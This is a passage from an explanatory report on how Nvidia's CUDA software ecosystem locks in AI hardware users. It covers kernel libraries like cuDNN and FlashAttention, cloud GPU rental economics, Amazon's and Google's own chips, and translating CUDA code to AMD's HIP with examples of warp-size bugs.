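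The 2014 version used this one method for every shape. Chetlur and colleagues had considered Fourier transforms but rejected them, mainly because they took too much memory. Nvidia added them in 2015 because they are faster for large filters. In 2016 it added Winograd's method, which produces four outputs of a three-by-three filter with 16 multiplications instead of 36. No method is fastest for every shape, so a framework can have cuDNN either pick a likely best method using a quick rule of thumb based on the shape, or run each candidate on the real shape and keep the fastest. PyTorch users turn on the timed search with `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = True`, which slows the first step but speeds up the thousands that follow, provided the shapes stay the same.

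The reported speed-ups were useful but modest. On a Tesla K40, cuDNN's convolutions ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of Krizhevsky's and 1.0 to 1.41 times the speed of Caffe's. A standard Caffe model trained 36 per cent faster overall, which cut training time by about a quarter. Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured a 30 per cent gain on its own convolutions.

Framework developers readily gave up their own code for cuDNN, more because it saved them maintenance than because it was faster. A specialist's kernel could still beat the library in places. Chetlur and colleagues found that cuDNN reached 23 to 35 per cent of theoretical peak on the K40 and 30 to 51 per cent on the newer GTX 980, and users didn't have to retune anything. cuDNN was also easy to adopt. Caffe's core didn't change, users set one flag when they installed Caffe, and anything that cuDNN didn't cover fell back to Caffe's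 old kernels. Evan Shelhamer, who co-wrote Caffe, was also a co-author of the cuDNN paper.

Only people who wanted to leave CUDA saw the drawback. AMD engineers could translate Caffe's hand-written kernels, but not cuDNN or cuBLAS, because Nvidia shipped both as compiled code. Chetlur and colleagues noted that others could implement cuDNN's routines for other platforms. AMD released its equivalent, MIOpen, in 2017, three years after cuDNN.

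### How each new method strengthens the lead

By then most researchers had Nvidia GPUs, so anyone with an idea for a faster kernel tuned it for the chip on their own desk, which most of their readers also had. The new method ran well on Nvidia GPUs first, and often only on them for a while. People who needed it that year bought or rented Nvidia GPUs, which gave the next author even more reason to write for those GPUs. These are Farrell and Klemperer's indirect network effects, with kernel authors as the other group in the market.

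FlashAttention is a useful example because it has been rewritten for three generations of Nvidia chips. Language models spend much of their time on attention, which scores how relevant each token (a word or fragment of text) is to every other. For a text of 4,096 tokens, this produces about 16.8 million scores, and a model repeats the process many times. Ordinary PyTorch code wrote all the scores to the GPU's main memory, read them back to apply softmax, wrote the result and read it again.

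Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, combined these steps into one kernel that works on tiles small enough for on-chip memory. Softmax needs the total of a whole row, but the kernel processes only part of a row at a time. It therefore keeps a running total and the largest score so far, and rescales the total when it finds a larger score. This gives the same result without writing the full grid of scores to main memory. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that FlashAttention runs two to three times as fast as standard PyTorch. Dao and colleagues wrote the kernel in CUDA to get fine control over memory.

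| Version | Published | Nvidia chip it targeted | AMD and TPU versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | A100 | AMD had a separate port by mid-2023; Google had a TPU kernel by the end of 2023 |
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | A100 | AMD's code joined the main project in July 2024 |
| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | H100 | AMD wrote its own attention kernels |
| FlashAttention-4 | 2026 | B200 | AMD wrote its own attention kernels |

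AMD was about a year behind on each of the first two versions of FlashAttention, and its code for the second arrived in the same month as the third. Later versions depended on features of particular Nvidia chips, so translating them directly made little sense. The fourth is designed around an imbalance in Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Nvidia doubled the speed of matrix multiplication on Blackwell but didn't speed up the units that calculate exponentials by as much, so softmax became the bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 replaces some of those exponentials with polynomial approximations and skips rescaling when it isn't needed. These techniques may not be worth using on a chip with a different balance.

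Nvidia's own customers also had to wait. The H100 began shipping in late 2022, but FlashAttention-2 used only about 35 per cent of the chip's peak speed, and the third version did not come out until July 2024. The central idea had also been tried on Google's chips first. In December 2021, two Google researchers, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, showed how to compute attention piece by piece in far less memory, and they tested the method on TPUs. Nvidia's users were the first to get a version that was also much faster. It came largely from outside researchers, whereas AMD had to pay engineers for its ports.

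Researchers have kept optimising software for Blackwell. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) and *FLAMIA* (2026) both speed up attention on Blackwell by using four-bit numbers, and *FLAMIA* started from another group's published Blackwell kernel. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) beat FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3 per cent on the B200. They wrote their kernel in an extension of Triton, a language that can also target AMD's chips, but tuned it for Blackwell. Even within Blackwell, kernels for the consumer cards need a redesign before they can make full use of the data-centre chips, according to *MpFA* (2026).

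Chips look slower than they are when software isn't tuned for them. In July 2025 the model-hosting company Hugging Face wrote three kernels for AMD's MI300X data-centre GPU. One of them, for an activation function called SwiGLU, ran between 27 and 100 per cent faster than the kernel already in use on the same chip. Hugging Face's *Creating custom kernels for the AMD MI300* (2025) attributes the gap to the habit of launching new methods with a "day 0" kernel, which is usually tuned only for the latest Nvidia hardware.

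By 2026 the delays were shorter but uneven. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that AMD's tuned set-ups for the model GLM-5 arrived 14 weeks after the model did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran on AMD's MI355X one day after its release in April, but at 20 tokens a second per GPU it was barely usable. Twenty-six days and 31 sets of optimisations later it reached 2,256, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. Newer uses still tend to start on Nvidia. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that AI agents now dominate the traffic that deployed models handle. Their sessions have many turns and can run to a million tokens. *CHUNDER* (Lemphers, Twelftree and colleagues, 2026), which brought million-token texts to AMD's chips in October, describes the existing software for open models as still heavily CUDA-based.

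### Names and numbers that assume Nvidia

Many scripts also depend on CUDA in a smaller way, through its name. PyTorch's developers called the GPU "cuda" when they supported only Nvidia's, and users wrote that word into their scripts. AMD kept the name in its version of PyTorch, so `torch.cuda.is_available()` returns `True` on a machine with an AMD GPU. Intel chose its own name, "xpu", so people who switch to its GPUs have to edit their scripts.

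AMD's choice saved its users a lot of work, but it left them with software in which "cuda" sometimes means any GPU and sometimes means Nvidia's. A set-up that AMD's engineers helped publish in September 2026 for vLLM, a program that serves language models to users, still includes a harmless setting with CUDAGRAPH in its name. A user's complaint on vLLM's forum, *ROCm/vLLM issues compared to CUDA/vLLM*, describes a worse problem on an MI300X. vLLM warned that it was using default kernel settings that might be slow, but the script that generates better settings wouldn't run because the machine failed its check for CUDA.

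Hard-coded constants can make a kernel return a wrong result without reporting an error. Nvidia's warps have 32 threads, while those of the MI300X have 64. Suppose a kernel has to add up one number from each thread in a warp. The threads can combine their numbers in pairs, which halves the number of partial sums each round, so 32 numbers take five rounds. If the programmer has hard-coded five rounds, a warp of 64 threads ends with two partial sums, and a kernel that reads only the first leaves out half the numbers.

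AMD is now giving way on this too. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, found that AMD's new MI455X runs threads in groups of 32 and has a unit for moving data that is almost identical to Nvidia's. Both changes may have had good engineering reasons, but they recall the typewriter makers who gave in to QWERTY. The switch creates extra work for AMD, which spent years writing kernels for groups of 64. Because the MI455X has a completely different instruction set from its predecessor, AMD now needs two sets of kernels and has to test both.

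### Tests that can stop a change

Popular AI software changes too fast to check by hand. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, counts 1,918 changes to vLLM in June 2026, or 64 a day. Each proposed change triggers automated tests drawn from 266 jobs in 37 groups. A change that works on Nvidia's H100 may fail to compile on AMD's chips or alter a model's answers there.

A merge-blocking, or gating, test must pass before anyone can add a change to vLLM, so the person who wrote the change has to fix any failure. If the test is only advisory, the change goes in anyway and somebody finds the damage later. When the tests for Nvidia's chips block changes and the same tests for AMD's chips do not, AMD's engineers spend their time repairing what other people have broken. Leaving CUDA then requires ongoing maintenance as well as the initial work of switching.

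Such faults can be serious. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* describes an error in how the program read stored data on the MI300X. The model MiniMax M3 kept producing answers, but it scored 1 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 96 per cent after the fix. Nvidia's users encounter faults too. In May 2026 vLLM's maintainers released a version that broke one model on Blackwell and badly slowed another, because no test at the time ran those models from end to end on that hardware.

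AMD's position has improved quickly. The share of vLLM's test groups that passed on AMD's chips rose from 37 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 93 per cent by mid-January 2026, according to AMD's *ROCm Becomes a First-Class Platform in the vLLM Ecosystem* (ROCm is AMD's open-source counterpart to CUDA). However, a test can count as passing even if it has no power to block a code change when it fails. In June 2026 vLLM added blocking AMD tests for eight major groups. AMD wanted its blocking tests to reach at least 90 per cent of CUDA's coverage by its conference in July but missed the target. Shan and colleagues wrote that week that progress had "massively regressed".

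They attributed this to a shortage of machines. vLLM's tests run on hardware that chip makers and cloud companies lend to the project, and AMD's managers had moved GPUs away from the team responsible for vLLM. By the same account, AMD's developers had less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia's had.

AMD did better with SGLang, another open-source program for serving models. From June, SGLang's nightly tests ran DeepSeek's models across two AMD machines, one processing the prompt and the other generating the answer. But nightly tests catch a fault only after the faulty change has been merged. For the MI455X, SGLang's nightly job in July built the software but didn't test it. AMD had hoped to have proper nightly tests for that chip in both programs by July, but the date slipped to October.

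The July assessment appears to be the latest direct comparison of blocking tests, so AMD's current share is uncertain. vLLM's releases show a similar imbalance, with each one in July including eight ready-made container images for CUDA and one for AMD. However, the project's nightly speed and accuracy checks were unusually even for this software, covering two AMD chips and two Nvidia chips.

### Did the hardware pick the ideas?

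If researchers try new ideas on Nvidia's chips first, the chips may also influence which ideas survive. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had the essential parts by 1989, including convolutional networks and backpropagation, the standard method of training. The field took about two more decades to accept them, partly because CPUs were bad at the enormous matrix multiplications they required. Several parallel computers of the 1980s didn't help because their designers had built them for programs that reasoned by logical rules. Revenue from video games later funded the development of GPUs. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later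 another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This shows that hardware can delay a good idea by decades, but not that it made a worse idea win, which the definition requires. Nobody designed backpropagation for graphics cards, but it happened to suit them. Hardware also wasn't the only thing missing. The DanNet team had GPUs in 2011 and still didn't convert the field, which Hsu attributes to the smaller datasets.

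The evidence is better after 2012, when researchers began to fit their ideas to the chips. Krizhevsky split AlexNet into two halves that exchanged data only at certain layers, because each of his cards had just three gigabytes of memory. A more important example is attention, for which many researchers before 2022 proposed approximations that needed less arithmetic than the exact method. Dao and colleagues observed that these often saved little time, because moving data took longer than calculating. The approximations lost much of their appeal once FlashAttention, a kernel for Nvidia's chips, made the exact method fast. So the kernel influenced which method researchers preferred, but so did accuracy, which approximations can reduce.

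Hooker also cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design that Google researchers found ran reasonably well on CPUs but terribly on GPUs and TPUs. They may have been a missed opportunity or a dead end, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on other hardware. AI research also influences hardware design. Nvidia has built special matrix units into its data-centre chips since 2017 because neural networks had already become the dominant approach.

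The hardware lottery favours chips that multiply matrices, including Google's and AMD's, so it explains the rise of the GPU better than Nvidia's lead over other accelerators. It may even help Nvidia's rivals, because a field that relies on matrix multiplication and attention gives them only a short list of kernels to tune. They have much less reason to tune for an unusual idea that only a few people are working on, so those people will probably stay on CUDA.

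## From 2016: cloud providers make Nvidia GPUs the default to rent

Amazon began renting out Nvidia GPUs in November 2010, nearly six years before Microsoft. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), charged $2.10 an hour for a machine with two Tesla M2050 cards, according to AWS's *New EC2 Instance Type*. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, wrote in a blog post, All Things Distributed's *Expanding the Cloud* (2010), that companies had known for years that GPUs would speed up their calculations. But they saw a large purchase as risky while the chips and the ways of programming them were changing so fast, and renting left that risk with Amazon.

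Renting could also have made it easier to leave Nvidia. A laboratory that owns its cards has to replace them to change supplier, while one that rents can stop paying at the end of the hour and is tied only by its software and skills. AWS listed OpenCL among the ways to program its new machines, but all the GPUs in them were Nvidia's, and Vogels explained CUDA's kernels and thread blocks in his post without mentioning OpenCL.

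### Three clouds choose the same card

Microsoft, AWS and Google all chose Nvidia's Tesla K80 for the GPU machines they launched between August 2016 and February 2017. Microsoft opened a preview on 4 August 2016 (Microsoft, *Azure N-Series preview availability*, 2016) and put its machines on general sale on 1 December. It advertised them for deep learning, DNA sequencing and other work that ran on CUDA (Microsoft, *Azure N-Series*, 2016). AWS launched its P2 machines, with up to 16 GPUs each, on 29 September. Google followed on 21 February 2017, charging $0.70 per GPU per hour (Barrus, *GPUs are now available for Google Compute Engine and Cloud Machine Learning*, 2017).

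In November 2016 Google said it would rent out Nvidia's K80 and P100 for AI, and an AMD card, the FirePro S9300 x2, only for remote workstations, according to The Register's *'G' is for 'Google' and 'GPU' and 'gaining on other clouds'* (2016). This split made commercial sense because none of the main frameworks officially supported AMD yet, so few customers could have trained a network on the AMD card. When the service opened the following February, it offered only the K80.

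Over the next year, the three providers started offering newer Nvidia chips. Google added the P100 in September 2017, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google adds new Nvidia cloud GPUs to accelerate machine learning* (2017). AWS began renting out the V100 in October, and Microsoft added the P100 in December.

### Why a cheaper chip can earn less

A cloud provider pays for a chip whether or not anybody rents it. Suppose it can buy an Nvidia chip for $30,000 or an equally fast rival for $15,000, keeps either for five years, and rents out the rival at a 10 per cent discount. Customers rent the Nvidia chip around the clock. Fewer of them have software that runs on the rival, so it sits idle 40 per cent of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

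| | Nvidia chip | Rival chip |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, per year of use | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Power, space and staff, per year | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Rent per hour | $2.00 | $1.80 |
| Hours rented per year | 8,760 | 5,256 |
| Rent received per year | $17,520 | $9,461 |
| Profit per year | $9,520 | $4,461 |

If customers rented the rival chip all year, it would earn the provider a profit of $10,768 and be the better purchase. It would have to be rented about 92 per cent of the time to match the Nvidia chip's profit. At 60 per cent, the provider would earn less from the rival chip than from Nvidia's, even if it got the rival chip for free.

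Providers therefore buy chips that most customers can use without changing their programs, and customers write programs for the chips that providers offer. This is another indirect network effect, and a rival chip maker can't easily break it by cutting prices. A provider has more reason to buy rival chips if one large customer reserves them years ahead, or if it can keep them busy with its own work. The same is true in a shortage, when customers who can't get an Nvidia chip may take whatever is available.

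### Ready-made machines and trained staff

To use a P2 machine, Jeff Barr of AWS first installed Nvidia's driver and the CUDA toolkit, accepting licence agreements and typing in file paths. Most customers could skip these steps because Amazon was also releasing a machine image for deep learning, as Barr explained in AWS's *New P2 Instance Type for Amazon EC2*. A machine image is a stored copy of a complete disk from which a rented machine can start. This one came with Caffe, Theano, TensorFlow, Torch and another framework, MXNet, already installed and tested, so a beginner could start training a network on CUDA without having chosen it.

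The providers also sold managed services, which run customers' programs for them. Google connected its GPUs to Cloud Machine Learning, which could spread one TensorFlow training job over several machines. In February 2018 it made GPUs more widely available in Kubernetes Engine, a service that runs containers (programs packaged with the libraries they need). Tamura (2018) suggested in *GPUs in Kubernetes Engine now available in beta* that customers package their CUDA work this way. Containers are easy to move between machines, but one that includes Nvidia's compiled libraries still needs an Nvidia GPU.

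Staff skills were harder to package. Vogels had warned in 2010 that GPU programming took a "very specific mindset" and knowledge of the particular device. Snowflake, a data company and major AWS customer, trained its language model Arctic on rented Nvidia H100s because it had designed the model on CUDA. Its chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said in Business Insider's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance* that familiarity with CUDA made it hard to change chips, especially when the results might be unexpected. He also thought Nvidia's GPUs might be years ahead in performance and cost, so Snowflake might have chosen them anyway.

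### Nvidia keeps gaming cards out of data centres

Until late 2017, a hosting company could save a lot of money by filling its servers with gaming cards. The GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cost $699, while the V100, Nvidia's new data-centre card, cost over $9,000, according to The Register's *Nvidia* (2018). The V100 was about 20 times as fast at high-precision arithmetic, but much research didn't need that precision.

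Nvidia then added a clause to the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers saying that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. Anyone could still buy the cards, but they ran at full speed only with Nvidia's driver. The Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet dated the change to 30 November 2017. On 21 December, after a written notice from Nvidia, it temporarily stopped offering new servers of the affected type, according to a statement that TechPowerUp reproduced. The Register found a cached copy of the licence from 31 December without the clause, but it was probably out of date.

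Nvidia told The Register that it had never designed these cards to run day and night in crowded racks, and that it did not intend to stop smaller-scale research. Lambda Labs' *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* points out that the licence did not define "datacenter", so users had to guess where the limit was. The clause was still in the licence in 2026, alongside a ban on using the software for commercial hosting.

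The engineering argument has some merit, but the blockchain exception weakens it, because cryptocurrency miners also run cards day and night in crowded racks. A more likely motive was to charge data centres more than gamers for similar chips. Nvidia could do this partly because customers couldn't easily move their CUDA programs to a cheap AMD card. Farrell and Klemperer's theory predicts higher prices like these once early bargains have attracted users.

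### Changing clouds is easier than changing chips

Sacra's *NVIDIA access creates cloud lock-in*, which draws on a customer interview, describes a robotics company that treats GPU clouds as interchangeable and moves between them in a day or two. The company sets up its own machines and chooses providers mostly on price and reliability. A customer with huge amounts of data or many managed services would need longer to move, but its CUDA code would still run at the new provider.

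Customers have a sensible reason to stay with CUDA apart from the cost of rewriting code. A company that writes for Nvidia's chips can rent them from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or a specialist such as CoreWeave. If it tunes its kernels for Amazon's Trainium, it can run them only on Amazon's machines. It would then depend less on Nvidia but more on Amazon, which could raise the rent. Amazon has discussed selling its chips to others, but nobody had reported a completed sale by June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026).

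Cloud providers find it hard to stand out when their competitors rent out identical chips, and much of what customers pay goes to Nvidia. Google and Amazon therefore both had good reasons to design their own chips.

### Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium

Google had used its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in its data centres since 2015. In November 2016, when Google announced its plan to rent out GPUs, VentureBeat reported that the company was also preparing to run its Cloud Vision service on TPUs. Cloud Vision customers sent in pictures and received descriptions, so they didn't have to know which chip the service used.

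Google opened TPUs to outside programmers in February 2018, the same day it announced the beta of GPUs in Kubernetes Engine. At first customers had to write their models in TensorFlow. Google later added support for JAX and PyTorch, but for years it rented out TPUs only through its own cloud. Its biggest success with an outside customer came in October 2025, when the AI company Anthropic announced it would use up to a million TPUs.

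Amazon's chip effort grew out of its 2015 purchase of Annapurna Labs, a chip-design start-up, for about $350 million. Annapurna's engineers first designed Arm processors for general computing on AWS. They followed these with two AI chips, Inferentia for running trained models in 2018 and Trainium for training models in 2020. Programmers use both AI chips through Neuron, Amazon's counterpart to CUDA.

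Few customers used Amazon's own chips at first. According to an internal Amazon document from April 2024, obtained by Business Insider, AWS's largest customers had used Trainium 0.5 per cent as much as Nvidia's GPUs in the previous year, and Inferentia 2.7 per cent as much. Amazon's staff repeatedly named CUDA as the biggest obstacle, and wrote in one document that Neuron's current design "prevents migration from NVIDIA CUDA".

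Missing features caused some of the trouble. Meta, Netflix and others had asked Amazon to support fully sharded data parallel training, which spreads a model over many chips so that each chip stores only part of it. They wouldn't consider Trainium for training without it. Amazon could fix this by improving Neuron, without changing anyone's habits.

The documents also describe a shortage of Nvidia GPUs at AWS. The obvious remedy was to move customers to Amazon's own chips, but some of its largest customers refused, and Amazon recorded delayed services and millions of dollars of revenue at risk. Switching costs are a natural explanation for why customers would turn down an available chip in favour of a scarce one.

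Customers also had reasons to prefer Nvidia's chips that would have applied even if moving their code had cost nothing. Some told Amazon that Inferentia performed worse than Nvidia's GPUs for the money. The AI start-up Cohere later found that the first two generations of Trainium underperformed the H100, and that the second was hard to get and often suffered service disruptions, according to Telecomlive's *Amazon “grateful” on customer feedback on its AI chips vs Nvidia’s*. Amazon's own retail division had used Nvidia GPUs to build an image-making tool.

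### Who can afford to use another chip

Porting a program costs about the same however many chips it will run on, so large users recover the cost much faster. Suppose porting costs $2 million and the new chip cuts computing bills by 30 per cent. A company that spends $1 million a year on computing needs almost seven years to recover the cost, by which time the chip is obsolete. A company that spends $1 billion a year recovers it in less than three days.

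Cloud providers are in the best position to move away from CUDA. They employ the people who designed their chips, and they can sell a chip's output without selling access to the chip. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, send text to an AI model and pay for the answers. Amazon has said that most of this work runs on Trainium, its own chip. Those customers did not have to port any software. Using Bedrock is probably the easiest way for a small company to avoid CUDA, although the company then depends on Amazon's service and the models it offers.

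A few AI companies are large enough to do their own porting. Anthropic's early use of Trainium is weak evidence of free choice, because Amazon had invested about $4 billion in the company on terms that required it to use Amazon's chips. Its later commitments are stronger evidence. *Amazon’s AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) described Trainium clusters for Anthropic that would draw several gigawatts of power. By May 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to rent large amounts of Trainium capacity, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s Trainium AI chips gain traction with developers as software matures* (2026). Advance commitments this large remove most of the risk that the chips will stand idle.

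Amazon adapted its software to these customers first. A Trainium chip contains several cores, and a setting determines how many of them a program treats as one. SemiAnalysis says expert kernel writers at Amazon and Anthropic want to control cores singly or in pairs, while most researchers want eight cores to act as a single device so that they don't have to divide up the work as much. Amazon planned to support the experts' settings from Trainium3's launch, but the researchers' setting only from mid-2026.

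Ordinary customers who write their own programs have been the slowest to move. They began to show more interest in 2026 as Amazon improved its software, including TorchNeuron, which runs PyTorch programs on Trainium. Parameter reports that in one test inference cost up to 35 per cent less on Trainium than on the H100, but it attributes the growing interest mainly to the shortage of Nvidia's chips. Amazon publicises start-ups that have saved even more, but it picks these examples, and they don't show how many customers tried Trainium and gave up.

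Inference is also easier to move off CUDA than training, because a team can first move one finished model and compare its answers on the old and new chips. An error in training may appear only after weeks of expensive computing. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a Korean chip start-up, goes further in The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*, saying that CUDA "is no longer a factor" in inference. His company competes with Nvidia, so this is partly a sales pitch.

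### Microsoft drops AMD and returns

Microsoft tried to reduce its dependence on Nvidia by renting out AMD's MI300X in its Azure cloud from 2024. It then skipped AMD's next two chips, the MI325X and the MI355X. Shan and colleagues say this was because the MI300X's high-bandwidth memory, which Samsung supplied, was unreliable and AMD's software was poor. They date Microsoft's decision to 2023, which seems too early, since AMD launched the MI300X only in December of that year.

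Only the second reason, bad software, has much to do with CUDA. Faulty memory would have driven Microsoft away from any supplier. Bad software hurt AMD more than it would have hurt Nvidia in 2007, because Azure's customers could already run their programs on Nvidia's GPUs.

On 20 July 2026 Microsoft announced that it would return to AMD with machines based on the MI455X. Microsoft (2026) says the machines are for inference, and AMD (2026) says they will serve both Microsoft's own AI services and outside customers. Shan and colleagues expect their main user to be OpenAI, which can also earn AMD shares through its purchases. If they are right, Microsoft doesn't have to find thousands of small customers willing to port their code. AMD planned to start shipping the racks in the second half of the year, but production was slow in July.

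Microsoft's return suggests that a large provider can leave a supplier and come back within a few years. But Microsoft has been cautious in assigning the chips only to inference, mostly for users with strong engineering teams, and it still offers Nvidia's latest systems.

### What Nvidia's sales do and don't measure

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that this was about 93 per cent of the company's revenue.

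Estimates of market share are much less precise. The research firm Omdia put Nvidia at roughly 80 per cent of the market for AI chips in 2024, according to Business Insider. Digital Applied gave the same figure in June 2026, but it is a business blog and may have been repeating an older estimate. The percentage also depends on how analysts count chips that nobody sells. Google doesn't buy its TPUs at a market price, so they can do a lot of computing without adding to anyone's chip sales. Amazon's chip business, which includes its Arm processors, reached a rate of about $20 billion a year in early 2026, but Digital Applied notes that this figure is based on the prices Amazon charges itself.

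Most of Nvidia's growth reflects the boom in AI, and lock-in can't explain why sales doubled in one year. Supply matters too. StorageNewsletter's *Nvidia* (2025) quotes Jensen Huang as saying in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out". When every good chip sells, market shares depend heavily on which companies have secured factory capacity and memory. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Even a rival with perfect software would have to compete for the same capacity and memory.

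Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion to everyone else. Sales to everyone else had grown by 195 per cent, which implies growth of only about 71 per cent for the hyperscalers. This gap is consistent with companies that have their own chips replacing some of their Nvidia purchases, but it doesn't prove it, because new AI clouds and industrial customers were also starting from a much lower base.

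Nvidia also keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of making its products. A margin that high shows that customers have few good alternatives now, though scarcity would raise prices even if nobody depended on CUDA. The company is also using its money to strengthen its position with developers. In November 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, whose engineers had written kernels for AMD's chips. Amazon had named Hugging Face as a partner in bringing open-source developers to its own chips.

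Nvidia's sales during a shortage make its customers look more loyal than they are, because many would take another chip if they could get one. Over a longer period, the shortage may weaken the lock-in, because a company that ports its software to Trainium when Nvidia's GPUs are sold out will still have the ported version when they are back in stock.

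## From 2016: translating CUDA code for AMD chips, and the legal limits

In November 2015 AMD offered to convert programmers' existing CUDA code instead of asking them to learn yet another system. Its new programming interface, HIP, reproduces most of CUDA's functions under different names. AMD made HIP part of ROCm, the open-source GPU software it first released in 2016, and has stayed with it longer than with any of its earlier systems. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026), dated 5 October, list new HIP functions, support for more GPUs and updated maths libraries.

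### Translating a short kernel

To double every number in a list on an Nvidia GPU, a programmer might write this:

```
__global__ void scale(float *x, float a, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) x[i] = a * x[i];
}

cudaMalloc(&d, bytes);
cudaMemcpy(d, h, bytes, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice);
scale<<<4096, 256>>>(d, 2.0f, n);
cudaMemcpy(h, d, bytes, cudaMemcpyDeviceToHost);
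cudaFree(d);
```

The kernel comes first. The remaining lines run on the CPU. They reserve memory on the GPU, copy the list there, start 4,096 blocks of 256 threads, copy the result back and release the memory. AMD's free translation tools, known together as hipify, replace five names:

| CUDA | HIP |
|---|---|
| `cudaMalloc` | `hipMalloc` |
| `cudaMemcpy` | `hipMemcpy` |
| `cudaMemcpyHostToDevice` | `hipMemcpyHostToDevice` |
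| `cudaMemcpyDeviceToHost` | `hipMemcpyDeviceToHost` |
| `cudaFree` | `hipFree` |

The kernel doesn't change, because HIP uses CUDA's names for threads and blocks. The line that launches it doesn't change either, because AMD's compiler accepts CUDA's triple angle brackets. Once hipify has also replaced CUDA's header file with HIP's, the program compiles and runs on an AMD GPU.

Real programs often need few changes too. AMD's *Porting CUDA code to HIP* shows a scan of an Nvidia sample in which hipify has to replace 15 references in 512 lines. For another sample, in AMD's *HIPIFY Documentation* (2026), the tool changed 34 of 174 lines in less than half a second. In 2016 AMD said that porting Caffe, an early deep-learning framework, had taken less than a week, and that 99.6 per cent of its 55,000 lines needed no editing by hand.

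Hipify has two main versions. hipify-perl searches for CUDA names and replaces them, so it works even on a computer without CUDA, but it can miss names that a program assembles from pieces. For example, if a programmer has defined a shorthand that turns `GPU(Malloc)` into `cudaMalloc`, hipify-perl misses it because the full name never appears in that line. hipify-clang analyses the code as a compiler does, which makes it more reliable, but it needs a working CUDA program and CUDA installed on the computer. In March 2026 the newest CUDA version it supported was 12.9.1, although Nvidia had released version 13.0 the previous August.

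The translated program also lacks the compatibility with later GPUs that PTX, Nvidia's intermediate code, gives CUDA programs. HIP programs normally contain machine code for particular AMD chips, so developers have to recompile them for a new generation of chips.

### A sum that assumes 32 threads

Hard-coded warp sizes, which can make a sum come out wrong on AMD's chips, occur even in widely used programs. llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, used to add up numbers across a warp with a loop equivalent to this one:

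```
for (int step = 16; step >= 1; step = step / 2)
    total = total + __shfl_xor_sync(0xffffffff, total, step, 32);
```

Each of the 32 threads in an Nvidia warp starts with one number, stored in `total`. In each of five rounds, the thread adds a partner's `total` to its own. The partners are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 places away, in that order. After the last round, every thread has the sum of all 32 numbers.

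In one of the MI300X's groups of 64, none of the five rounds passes numbers between threads 0 to 31 and threads 32 to 63. If every thread starts with the number 1, each half totals 32. If the next line of the program uses thread 0's number as the sum for the whole group, it gets 32 instead of 64, and no error message appears.

If the rest of the program also works in groups of 32, it collects both totals and gets the right answer. It may still be slow, because a block of only 32 threads occupies a whole 64-thread group on the chip and leaves half the lanes idle. According to AMD's *HIP C++ language extensions*, code that assumes 32 threads uses only half of the computing resources on such hardware.

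llama.cpp's developers repaired the loop in a change titled *HIP: Prepare reduction operators for wave 64*. They replaced the 16 with `width/2` and the final 32 with `width`, so that a group of 64 starts with partners 32 places apart and takes six rounds.

The number `0xffffffff` in the loop is a mask of 32 ones that marks which threads take part. Since version 7.0 of ROCm, AMD's compiler has required a 64-bit mask for this kind of function. The compile error alerts programmers to the problem, but if they only lengthen the mask, the program will compile and still leave out half the numbers. Code that builds its own masks with `1 << lane` has a related fault, because the result has only 32 bits and cannot include thread 40.

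AMD's gaming cards have used groups of 32 threads since 2019, so a kernel that works on a developer's home computer can fail on an MI300X. The new MI455X also uses 32, but programs have to work with both sizes until AMD's customers retire the older data-centre chips.

### What translation leaves undone

Other CUDA features have no equivalent for hipify to insert, or have one that means something slightly different.

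| In the CUDA program | What happens on AMD | What the programmer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| PTX instructions written directly into a kernel | The compiler doesn't recognise them | Rewrite that part for AMD's chips |
| A call to a library with no AMD counterpart | The build fails | Find or write a substitute |
| CUDA's warp matrix functions | HIP doesn't have them | Use a separate AMD library or rewrite the kernel |
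| `--maxregcount`, which limits registers per thread | AMD's compiler lacks this option | Set limits kernel by kernel |
| `__launch_bounds__(256, 4)` | It compiles, but the 4 has a new meaning | Change the 4 to 8 on chips with 64-thread groups |

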